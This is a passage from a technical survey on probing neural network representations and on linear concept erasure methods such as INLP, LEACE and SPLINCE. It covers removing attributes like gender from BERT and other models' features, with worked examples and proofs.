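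In this experiment BERT could see the word it was predicting, which made the task easy and unlike its training, where the word is hidden. When the word was hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little. The first row of the table is also hard to interpret, because a BERT vector has 768 entries and removing almost any 738 directions would ruin it.

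*LEACE* reran the experiment with coarse parts of speech, using its own formula in place of INLP. It removed the tags from one layer of BERT at a time, with the words visible, and ran the remaining layers normally. After twenty rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The formula deleted 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6. With the formula, the predictions changed only mildly until layer 8 and suffered most at layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech do best in earlier layers, so a researcher who relied on them would have looked in the wrong layers for where BERT uses it.

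The smaller intervention is more convincing, because a method that deletes nearly half of a vector probably deletes much besides parts of speech. The original study also gives the layer 11 result some support. Even with INLP, Elazar and colleagues found that layer 11 was the most important for visible words, with a loss of 41 points relative to random removal. For hidden words, the most important layers were layer 12 and those around layer 3, so which layers matter most depends on the task BERT is performing.

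If removing a property from an early layer has a small effect, that is weak evidence that the network does not depend on the property, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers after it were 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After removal from a later layer, the loss was 17 to 46 points. The peak at layer 11 may therefore occur partly because the network has only one layer left in which to rebuild the property.

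### Whether the probe found the intended concept

A probe for gender may rely on features that are only correlated with gender. This is unsurprising when those features improve its accuracy, as occupation might if most of the nurses in the data are women. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can happen even when the extra features don't improve accuracy.

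Suppose a network describes people by two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, the second positive for women and negative for men. The training data contain women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). Each gender has one surgeon and one nurse, so profession alone is useless for predicting gender, while the second number predicts it perfectly. A classifier that uses only the second number has a boundary at zero, and the nearest people are 1 away from it. A classifier that adds the two numbers also classifies everyone correctly, and its nearest people are 1.41 away. Training that maximises this distance, the margin, therefore gives profession the same weight as gender. Cross-entropy training approaches the same solution on separable data if it runs long enough without a limit on the weights.

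The general condition concerns the people nearest the boundary of the ideal classifier, who in this example are a female surgeon and a male nurse. Profession happens to separate these two, which is enough for the probe to use it.

Removing the direction such a probe found can introduce a gender bias that was not there before. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) replaces everyone's first number with half the difference between the profession and gender numbers. A profession classifier that used only the first number, and treated men and women alike, would now classify a female surgeon at (1, 3) as a nurse, because her first number has become −1. A method based on the class means would have changed only the second number here, because the average woman and the average man do not differ in profession. In most real data they do differ, and then any method that makes the means equal must also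 alter the information about profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained on examples with only one value of the concept, so the classifiers had no opportunity to learn to use it. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP should not have changed this classifier's accuracy. But accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, and it did not when they were uncorrelated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have taken the drop as evidence that the classifier relied on negation.

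Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In a further control, they gave the network the correct labels back after the removal and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which indicates that the removal also took out other information. This control would probably expose the worst failures that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it cannot distinguish a concept from something so closely correlated with it that the label restores both.

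A researcher can also test the probe by breaking the correlation. Kumar and colleagues train a clean probe on data in which the task label has a single value, such as biographies of surgeons only, where profession cannot help predict gender. They then compare the two probes on the groups that go against the correlation. If the original probe does much worse than the clean one on female surgeons and male nurses, it has probably been using profession.

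### Whether a low score means that the concept is absent

Two features can determine a concept completely and still be useless to a linear probe. Suppose each feature is either 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. The concept Z is 1 when the signs differ, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 0 when they agree, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes have mean (0, 0).

A linear probe gives each point a score of b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two points in each class are exact opposites, so their weighted parts cancel and their scores average to b. Cross-entropy is convex, so the average loss in each class is at least as high as the loss for a score of b. The probe therefore cannot achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the features, and its lowest possible loss is 0.69, which it gets by giving both classes a probability of one half. *LEACE* proves the general result for every convex loss and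 any number of classes with equal means.

Some linear classifiers do beat chance on these points. The rule "Z = 1 when x₁ + x₂ > −1" is wrong only at (1, 1), so its accuracy is 75%. Training with cross-entropy would not find this rule, because the loss at (1, 1) is too large. With x₁ + x₂ + 1 as the score, the average loss is 1.00, well above that of the constant answer. An MLP with hidden units max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂) classifies every point correctly, since the units add up to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. One feature was enough for the MLP in the earlier biographies example, but here neither feature alone is related to Z, so even a nonlinear method would find nothing if it examined the features one at a time.

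A trained network can produce this pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" for the player about to move. Suppose one number is 1 for that player's stones and −1 for the opponent's, and another is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A stone is then black when the signs agree and white when they differ, as in the four-point example. The low score was due to the choice of label, and an MLP could have recovered the colours by combining the two numbers.

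In many experiments, an MLP does no better than a linear probe. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed frozen language models for representations of misconceptions. The MLP scored lower than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons and was never ahead by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 565 examples, the MLP may have overfitted. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined how CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, represents spatial relations in a sentence. In the last layer, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the score from 0.066 to 0.086, but a linear probe on a plain list of the sentence's words scored 0.359. The encoder therefore more likely lost the relation than stored it in a nonlinear form. The evidence is not conclusive, since the same MLP did worse than the linear probe on the word lists and was evidently not the best possible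 classifier.

Other comparisons do find a gap, including Choi and colleagues' study of a speech model and the more recent *Steerable but Not Decodable*. The latter covers 72 combinations of a language model and a task. In ten of them, adding a vector to the model's features could steer it towards the right answer, but the "logit lens", which applies the model's own output weights to an earlier layer, could not extract the answer. An MLP could extract it in five of the ten. The logit lens is linear but is not trained for the task, so a trained linear probe might have succeeded in some of these cases too.

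### Features that are not linear

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent each concept as a direction in feature space. If it were true of every concept, linear probes would miss little and linear removal would be enough. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. Several models represent the numbers in an addition along a spiral. One type of recurrent network encodes a word's position in concentric shells.

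If the vectors for the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle, a linear probe can identify each day, because each day is the furthest point in its own direction. It can also separate the weekend from the working days by cutting off an arc. It cannot separate Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday from the other days, because no straight line has all three on one side and the rest on the other. A linear probe also cannot tell concentric shells apart if the vectors in each shell point in all directions, because every shell then has the same mean.

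A concept may also have its own direction and still be hard to extract. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap, but the overlap makes the concepts interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates the claim that features are represented linearly from the claim that a linear method can extract them. It proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. Even if every feature has to be linearly accessible, though, the number of features a model can store still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

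*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a linear direction, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some concepts well, including sentiment, gender and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues add that such evidence does not transfer automatically. One study of gender may compare "king" with "queen", and another may examine gender bias in sentences about nurses. A direction that works for the first may not capture the second, and a new model may represent both differently. A linear probe that finds gender in one dataset is therefore weak evidence that removing the same direction would be enough in another.

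### How powerful the probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether a better classifier makes a better probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the most accurate probe available. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the features and the label, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate. On this view, extracting the label is the same as learning the task. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

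They also reject using control tasks to choose a probe. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours classifiers that are bad at memorising. Memorising is part of knowing a language, since speakers have to learn what each word means.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a serious difficulty with their definition. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would give the same result for any other encoder that loses no information, so the result would reflect the language rather than the encoder.

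Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors identify the word as well as its context, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probe could not learn to extract all the information in BERT's vectors from about 38,000 labelled words.

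Despite these problems, the most accurate probe is the right choice for someone who wants to publish features without revealing gender, because others can use any classifier they like.

Hewitt and Liang argue for simple probes. A simple probe is less able to learn the task itself, so its success is better evidence that the encoder has made the information accessible. Kunz and Kuhlmann object that no theory establishes when a probe is too weak to learn a task on its own, and the linear probe's score of 71.2% on random tags suggests that even linear probes can do so. This objection does not matter when the downstream model will also be linear, because the only question then is what a linear model can extract.

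Voita and Titov propose a compromise, which is to allow any probe but count the effort it needs. They imagine that Alice has the features and the labels, Bob has only the features, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the scheme, she sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way. With K classes and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to the full dataset, the total length is

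t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | features),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Features from which a probe learns quickly produce a short code. Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two classes, and the first 100 cost 100 bits. If the probe then needs only 0.1 bits per label, the total is 190 bits. If it needs 0.9 bits per label until it has seen 500 labels and 0.1 after that, the total is 510 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

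Code length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's input layer, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also shows a larger gap between trained and random encoders than accuracy does. On part-of-speech tagging, the trained encoder had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the random one.

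Code length is most relevant to someone who will train a downstream model on few labels. It includes the early stages of learning, so it can reflect the differences that Dubois and colleagues found between encoders when labels are scarce. Code length still depends on the family of probes and the training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on. It is also a poor test of whether a removal has worked, because a long code for gender means that recovering gender takes many labels or a complicated classifier, and an adversary may have both.

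## How a concept is removed by projection in closed form

A linear removal method subtracts part of each feature vector so that linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept in what is left. Researchers first chose that part by hand, then by training a series of classifiers, and since 2022 they have been able to compute it from averages and covariances. *LEACE* established which of these calculations work and which one changes the features least.

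### From a hand-picked direction to the cross-covariance

Bolukbasi and colleagues derived their gender direction from ten word pairs they chose themselves. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, argued that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, so removing a few chosen by intuition leaves much of it in place. They instead used INLP, the procedure behind amnesic probing, to learn the directions from labelled examples. INLP repeats the removal over many rounds because, once the direction one classifier used is gone, a new classifier can usually find another that is partly informative. They tested it on GloVe, a public set of word vectors, with the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words. Before the removal, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximises the margin, separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds,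 its accuracy was 49.3%.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, explained why INLP can remove more directions than necessary. They described removal as a game between a predictor with weights θ, which should make the loss small, and an eraser with a projection P, which should make it large:

min over θ, max over P of Σₙ loss(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

P may be any orthogonal projection that deletes k directions. For least-squares regression on a binary concept, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete one direction, the covariance between the features and the label. INLP first deletes the direction of the regression's weights, which are that covariance multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The two directions are the same if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but they generally differ. When they differ, part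 of the covariance with the concept remains after the first round, and INLP has to continue.

They found no such formula for logistic regression, so their method, RLACE, uses gradient steps for that version of the game. Orthogonal projections are hard to optimize over this way because the average of two is usually not a projection. During training, RLACE therefore also allows these averages, which makes the set of permitted matrices convex.

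Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used no classifier. Their mean projection removes the component of every vector along the difference between the two class means, which makes the means equal. A concept with n classes needs n − 1 projections. On the GloVe words, one projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender, where INLP needed 10 to 15, and it preserved more of the words' original neighbours. INLP did better on some other tests, such as agreement with human judgements of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489, against 0.373 for mean projection). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvement by adding random projections after the mean projection, so it did not come from removing gender.

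A few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class, so a classifier may still separate most of the two classes after the projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore propose a second version that uses Tukey medians. Any flat cut through a class's Tukey median leaves many of the class's vectors on each side. This version guarantees that a classifier makes at least a certain number of errors, but finding the medians exactly takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

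Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), handles concepts with several values by taking a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix between features and labels. This gives perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the label. SAL deletes the first k directions, stopping when the next one's singular value falls below a set fraction of the largest. Stopping too early leaves some covariance behind.

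All these methods need data labeled for the concept. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) adapts SAL to data without these labels. It computes the cross-covariance between representations of users' self-descriptions and the features, then deletes the strongest directions of that matrix. This can remove gender only as far as the descriptions reveal it, and it also removes whatever else the descriptions have in common with the features. For Llama-3.1-8B on a mathematics dataset, the singular values declined gradually, so there was no obvious number of directions to delete.

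### What equal class means guarantee

*Null It Out* called features linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict the concept more accurately than by always guessing the most common class. *LEACE* replaced accuracy with loss. In its definition, features linearly guard a concept if no predictor of the form b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whichever convex loss one chooses. It proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

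- No linear predictor of the concept beats the best constant under any convex loss.
- The mean feature vector is the same in every class.
- Every feature has zero covariance with every component of the concept label.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

The last condition is a form of statistical parity, a common fairness criterion. It constrains only average scores, so decisions can still differ between the classes.

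To see why equal means are sufficient, take any linear predictor b + Wx, any convex loss L and any class i. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Within class i, this means

E[L(b + WX, i) | Z = i] ≥ L(E[b + WX | Z = i], i).

Because the predictor is linear, its average output equals its output for the average input, so the right-hand side is L(b + W E[X | Z = i], i). If every class has the same mean, this becomes L(b + W E[X], i). Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor's expected loss is at least that of always predicting the constant b + W E[X].

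The proof uses linearity only once, to replace a predictor's average output with its output at the average input. This step is not valid for a predictor that squares its input. In the biographies example, the feature that remains after the projection is 0 or 4 for women and 1 or 3 for men, so its square averages 8 for women and 5 for men. A predictor that uses the square can therefore beat a constant, even though both groups have a mean of 2.

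Equal means are also necessary, and cross-entropy is enough to prove it. Suppose the best linear predictor under cross-entropy is a constant. The probabilities it assigns must then equal the class frequencies P(Z = i), because no other constant has a lower loss. Since the constant is optimal, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to every weight is zero. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score of class i is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Multiplying this by the features and averaging gives

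P(Z = i) E[X] − P(Z = i) E[X | Z = i] = 0,

so every class has the mean E[X]. Put differently, if the means differ, a small weight in the right direction always lowers the loss.

Some other losses, such as the hinge loss used by SVMs, are less sensitive to differences between class means. Under hinge loss, a constant can be the best linear predictor even when the class means differ, for instance when one class is rare. An SVM that does no better than a constant predictor therefore does not prove that the features are linearly guarded.

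The connection to covariance is a short calculation. If the label is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

The covariance between feature i and the indicator for class j is zero exactly when the mean of feature i in class j equals its overall mean. A continuous concept, such as age, has no classes to compare. Zero covariance between the features and age still ensures that no linear predictor of age beats a constant, but only under squared error.

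### The LEACE formula

Suppose the correction has the form r(x) = Px + b, and write Σ_XZ for the cross-covariance matrix of the original features and the label. Then

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ.

Such a correction linearly guards the concept exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, whatever the offset b. Mean projection meets this condition. SAL meets it if it deletes as many directions as the rank of Σ_XZ, and for a binary concept it is then the same as mean projection.

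The correction has to be linear here because the covariance between the label and a nonlinear function of the features depends on the whole distribution of the features, not just on Σ_XZ. For the same reason, a nonlinear layer after the correction can undo it, as the MLP's hidden layer did in the biographies example. To remove a concept from a whole network, *LEACE* therefore fits a new correction at every layer.

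Many matrices meet the condition, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. Among the corrections that meet it, LEACE minimises the mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². Its derivation uses whitening, a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. From here on, W stands for the whitening matrix, not a probe's weights, and equals the inverse square root of the features' covariance matrix Σ_XX. If the features do not vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse, written with a superscript ⁺, replaces the inverse.

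1. Subtract the mean from the features and whiten them, which gives U = W(X − E[X]). The centred features are then W⁺U, and any linear correction of them has the form AU for some matrix A.
2. The correction guards the concept exactly when A WΣ_XZ = 0. Each row of A must be perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ.
3. The components of U are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the mean squared change, E‖AU − W⁺U‖², is simply the sum of the squared entries of A − W⁺.
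4. To minimise this sum, project each row of W⁺ onto the space perpendicular to those columns. The result is A = W⁺(I − P_WΣ), where I is the identity matrix and P_WΣ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ.
5. Multiply out and add the mean back:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_WΣ W (x − E[X]).

The solution stays the same even if the measure of change gives some features more weight than others, because each row of A is a separate minimisation problem.

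For a binary concept the formula has a simpler form. Let δ be the difference between the two class means and θ = Σ_XX⁻¹δ, which is proportional to the weights of a least-squares regression of the label on the features. Then

r(x) = x − δ · θᵀ(x − E[X]) / θᵀδ.

LEACE uses the regression weights θ to measure how strongly a vector expresses the concept, then subtracts that amount along the difference between the means, δ. Mean projection uses δ for both steps, while a round of INLP with least-squares regression uses θ for both.

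For example, suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The overall covariance matrix has rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), because the distance between the class means adds 1 to the variance of the first feature. Here δ = (2, 0) and θ is proportional to (1, −0.5), so LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.5x₂ from the first feature and leaves the second unchanged.

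| Method | Corrected features | Mean squared change | Difference between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP with regression, one round | (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂) | 1.4 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| INLP with regression, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection or SAL | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 1.75 | (0, 0) |

One round of INLP leaves a difference between the class means, and a second round removes both features. Mean projection discards the first feature. LEACE uses the correlation between the features to rebuild part of the first from the second. This doesn't reintroduce a difference between the class means, because the second feature has the same mean in both classes.

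LEACE is an oblique projection, so it can make a vector longer. In the example, it maps (0, 2) to (1, 2). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout a network, the features at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise rise. The mixture still guards the concept because both matrices map Σ_XZ to zero, so any weighted sum of them does too.

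*LEACE* compares its formula with INLP and RLACE by training logistic regressions to recover gender from BERT features of the biographies. Only LEACE reduced the regressions' accuracy to chance with a small change to the features. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the class means still differ slightly on new data. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of this difference scales with the number of features divided by the number of examples used for fitting. With BERT's 768 features, fitting on ten times as many biographies would reduce the squared length to about a tenth.

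### Smaller changes with labels or nonlinear functions

A correction that knows the concept label of every input can change the features less. *LEACE* derives the best correction of this kind, oracle LEACE:

r(x, z) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the label. With classes, this amounts to subtracting each class's own mean and adding the overall mean. In the two-class example it moves every point by 1, so the mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.75 for LEACE.

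Oracle LEACE needs labels at the time of use, and EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, warns that it can also add information about the concept in a nonlinear form. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 for 70% of women and 40% of men. With equal numbers of both, the best guess of gender from this feature is right 65% of the time. Oracle LEACE changes the women's values to −0.15 and 0.85 and the men's to 0.15 and 1.15. Both groups now average 0.55, as linear guardedness requires, but each value occurs in only one gender, so a nonlinear classifier can identify gender correctly every time.

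EleutherAI's free-form LEACE avoids the need for labels by letting the correction be any function of the features. It relies on f(x) = E[Z | X = x], the probability of each class given the features. For any correction r, the covariance of r(X) with Z equals its covariance with f(X), so it is enough to make r(X) uncorrelated with f(X). The smallest change that does this is to regress the features on f(X) and keep the residual:

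r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺ (f(x) − E[Z]),

where Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of f(X). In practice somebody has to estimate f, for example with a neural network. An inaccurate estimate can cost even the linear guarantee, because the formula depends on f(X) having the same covariance with Z as with itself.

If the features in the two-class example are normally distributed within each class, free-form LEACE makes a smaller mean squared change (about 1.56) than ordinary LEACE, but it leaves more class information that a nonlinear classifier can use. Ordinary LEACE keeps only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can recover the class. Free-form LEACE subtracts 3.11 (f(x) − 0.5) from the first feature, where f(x) is the probability that x belongs to the class at (1, 0). Because this correction levels off far from the boundary, the corrected first feature minus half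 the second exceeds 0.44 for 13% of that class and only 0.03% of the other. The smallest change that stops linear classifiers from recovering the class is therefore not necessarily the best choice against nonlinear ones.

### Keeping the task and refitting the head

Removing gender also removes some of the information about any task that correlates with it. The amount depends on how much the two overlap in the features. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses LEACE to measure this overlap. It erases one concept and records what fraction of a probe's advantage over a constant predictor is lost on another concept.

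*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE to try to prevent the loss. Like LEACE, SPLINCE requires the corrected features to have zero covariance with the concept Z, but it also requires their covariance with the task label Y to stay the same. Among the affine corrections that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change, and it also has a closed form. For a binary concept and task, both conditions can be met unless the features covary with the two labels in exactly the same direction.

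Suppose that in the two-class example the features' covariances with the task label are 0.4 and 0.2. SPLINCE then gives (2x₂, x₂), which preserves both covariances. LEACE reduces the first covariance to 0.1, and mean projection reduces it to zero. However, SPLINCE changes the features much more than LEACE does, by 4 compared with 1.75.

Whether preserving the covariance helps depends on whether and how the downstream model is refitted. LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection delete the same direction here (they have the same null space), so each output depends only on x₂. A linear head with weights w₁ and w₂ computes (0.5w₁ + w₂)x₂ from LEACE's features, (2w₁ + w₂)x₂ from SPLINCE's and w₂x₂ from mean projection's. The head can produce any multiple of x₂ in all three cases, so refitting it without regularisation gives the same best multiple and the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove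 this in general for erasers that share a null space. SPLINCE therefore has no advantage over LEACE or full-rank SAL when the head is refitted this way.

Regularisation changes this. To produce a score of s·x₂, the weights need a squared norm, w₁² + w₂², of at least s² after mean projection, 0.8s² after LEACE and 0.2s² after SPLINCE. A penalty on the squared norm therefore shrinks the task signal least with SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues show that the difference disappears as the penalty approaches zero. The choice of eraser also matters for a frozen head, which is trained on the original features and not refitted. SPLINCE exactly preserves the covariance between its score and the task.

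The same reasoning applies in part to nonlinear heads. When two of these erasers share a null space, a linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other without losing information. LEACE, full-rank SAL and SPLINCE therefore leave the same mutual information with gender, and none of them protects better than the others against an unrestricted nonlinear classifier. An MLP can absorb the linear map into its first layer, so it can represent the same functions after each eraser. It may still learn different functions, because gradient training from random weights depends on the scale of the features and usually includes weight decay.

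### Guarding the concept within each task class

Linear guardedness concerns averages over the whole dataset. Women and men can have the same mean representation overall even if their means differ among nurses and differ in the opposite direction among surgeons. "Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" (2020), which introduced INLP, addresses this in its fairness experiments by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, so that the removal also works within professions.

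He and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict. In their main example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest radiographs, and the concept to hide is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a feature averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, and a linear probe can use the difference to detect tubes. To make these averages equal without deleting the feature, a correction has to lower its values for images with a tube relative to other images with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use that shift to infer whether there is a tube.

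SPLINCE cannot avoid this conflict because it is designed to preserve the task's linear signal. He et al. also observed the remaining leakage in practice. After applying LEACE to features from four image encoders, using 85 pairs of face attributes, they could still detect the hidden attribute within task classes for every encoder.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to a concept label with two components. The first is Z minus its average among images with a collapsed lung, and it is set to zero for all other images. The second is defined the same way for images without a collapsed lung. This gives a single affine correction that needs no labels once fitted. On the radiographs, linear models recovered most of the accuracy in detecting collapsed lungs that they had lost with LEACE. Unlike with LEACE, however, a linear probe over the whole dataset can still infer the presence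 of a chest tube from the corrected features, through its correlation with the diagnosis.

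## What linear removal leaves for a downstream model

The guarantee of LEACE and the other projection methods covers only linear predictors of the concept. Gender may still influence the predictions of a downstream model trained for another task, such as predicting professions, depending on what that model does with its weighted sums.

### A classifier with two answers

Suppose an agency removes gender from the features of biographies, then trains a linear classifier on those features to predict whether each person is a nurse or a surgeon. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove two results about how much such a classifier's predictions can reveal about gender. Both results assume that linear classifiers can predict gender from the altered features only slightly better than chance, but they measure that advantage over chance differently.

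Their Theorem 3.2 measures usable information for a simplified family of linear classifiers with discretised outputs. Each classifier gives a fixed probability δ, such as 0.9, to the gender it predicts and 1 − δ to the other, however far the biography is from the boundary. If this family can extract less than ε bits about gender from the corrected features, it can also extract less than ε bits from the profession classifier's answers. The proof relies on the profession classifier having only two possible answers. A rule for predicting gender from those answers can choose "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons, do the reverse, or always choose the same gender. Each of these rules is also a linear or constant rule on the features, so the family could have applied it to them directly.

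Proposition 4.4 uses accuracy. It assumes that half the people are women and that no linear classifier predicts gender with an accuracy of ½ + ε or more. If Ŷ is the answer of any linear classifier with two answers, then

Σ_y |P(Ŷ = y | woman) − P(Ŷ = y | man)| ≤ 4ε.

With two answers, both terms of the sum equal g. Treating "nurse" as "woman" and "surgeon" as "man", or the reverse if that works better, turns the profession classifier into a gender classifier with accuracy ½ + g/2. This classifier is still linear, so its accuracy must be less than ½ + ε. Therefore g is less than 2ε, and the sum is less than 4ε.

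For example, if linear classifiers can predict gender with at most 52% accuracy, the profession classifier can label at most 4 percentage points more women than men as nurses, or the reverse. This holds even if 90% of the nurses are women, but the classifier then has to make many mistakes, because an accurate one would label far more women than men as nurses.

Features corrected by LEACE do not necessarily meet the assumption. In the four-point data, where Z is 1 when two features of ±1 have different signs, both classes have the same mean, but the rule "yes if x₁ + x₂ > −1" returns "yes" for every point with Z = 1 and only half the points with Z = 0. The two groups' shares of "yes" answers differ by 0.5, as do their shares of "no" answers, so the sum of the differences is 1. The best linear classifier of Z is right 75% of the time, which is 0.25 above chance, and 4 × 0.25 is also 1. The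 bound holds, but it allows a large difference between the groups.

Equal class means are therefore a weaker condition than the guardedness these results assume, since they limit a linear predictor's loss but not its accuracy. This is also a problem for Theorem 3.2, because with discretised outputs the loss depends only on accuracy. For two equally common classes and δ above ½, a classifier with accuracy a has a loss (a − ½) log₂(δ/(1 − δ)) bits lower than a constant classifier's, so the rule above extracts 0.79 bits when δ = 0.9.

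The theorem would be false without discretised outputs. Ordinary linear predictors can extract nothing about Z from the four points, but they can extract 0.31 bits from the rule's answers, because Z is always 0 after a "no" and is 1 two thirds of the time after a "yes". The threshold that turns a score into an answer is nonlinear, and here it makes information about Z usable to linear predictors. This can happen without anyone choosing the rule to reveal Z, since a classifier trained only on the task will learn the rule if the task label is "yes" at every point except (−1, −1).

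Ravfogel and colleagues also tested real features. They reduced BERT features of the biographies to 256 dimensions and corrected them with RLACE. Linear classifiers could then predict gender at most two points better than always guessing the more common one. For 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, they trained a linear classifier on the corrected features and a second one to predict gender from the first one's outputs. For comparison, they trained two such classifiers together to recover gender, without requiring the first to predict a profession. On new biographies, this adversarial pair recovered some gender information because RLACE's protection did not generalise perfectly. The ordinary profession classifiers revealed much less.

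### A choice among several classes

A softmax classifier for 28 professions computes a linear score for each one, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable profession. If the features have the same mean for women and men, so does each score. Earlier studies, including some by the same researchers, had concluded from this that the chosen label could not reveal gender. They applied this argument even to the output layer of a language model, which chooses from an entire vocabulary.

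The argument fails because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Profession i scores higher than profession j on one side of a linear boundary, but the classifier predicts a profession only if it scores higher than all the others. The predicted label therefore shows which of several regions a biography is in. A second classifier that receives only this label can assign a gender to each region. Together, the two classifiers form a neural network with one hidden layer.

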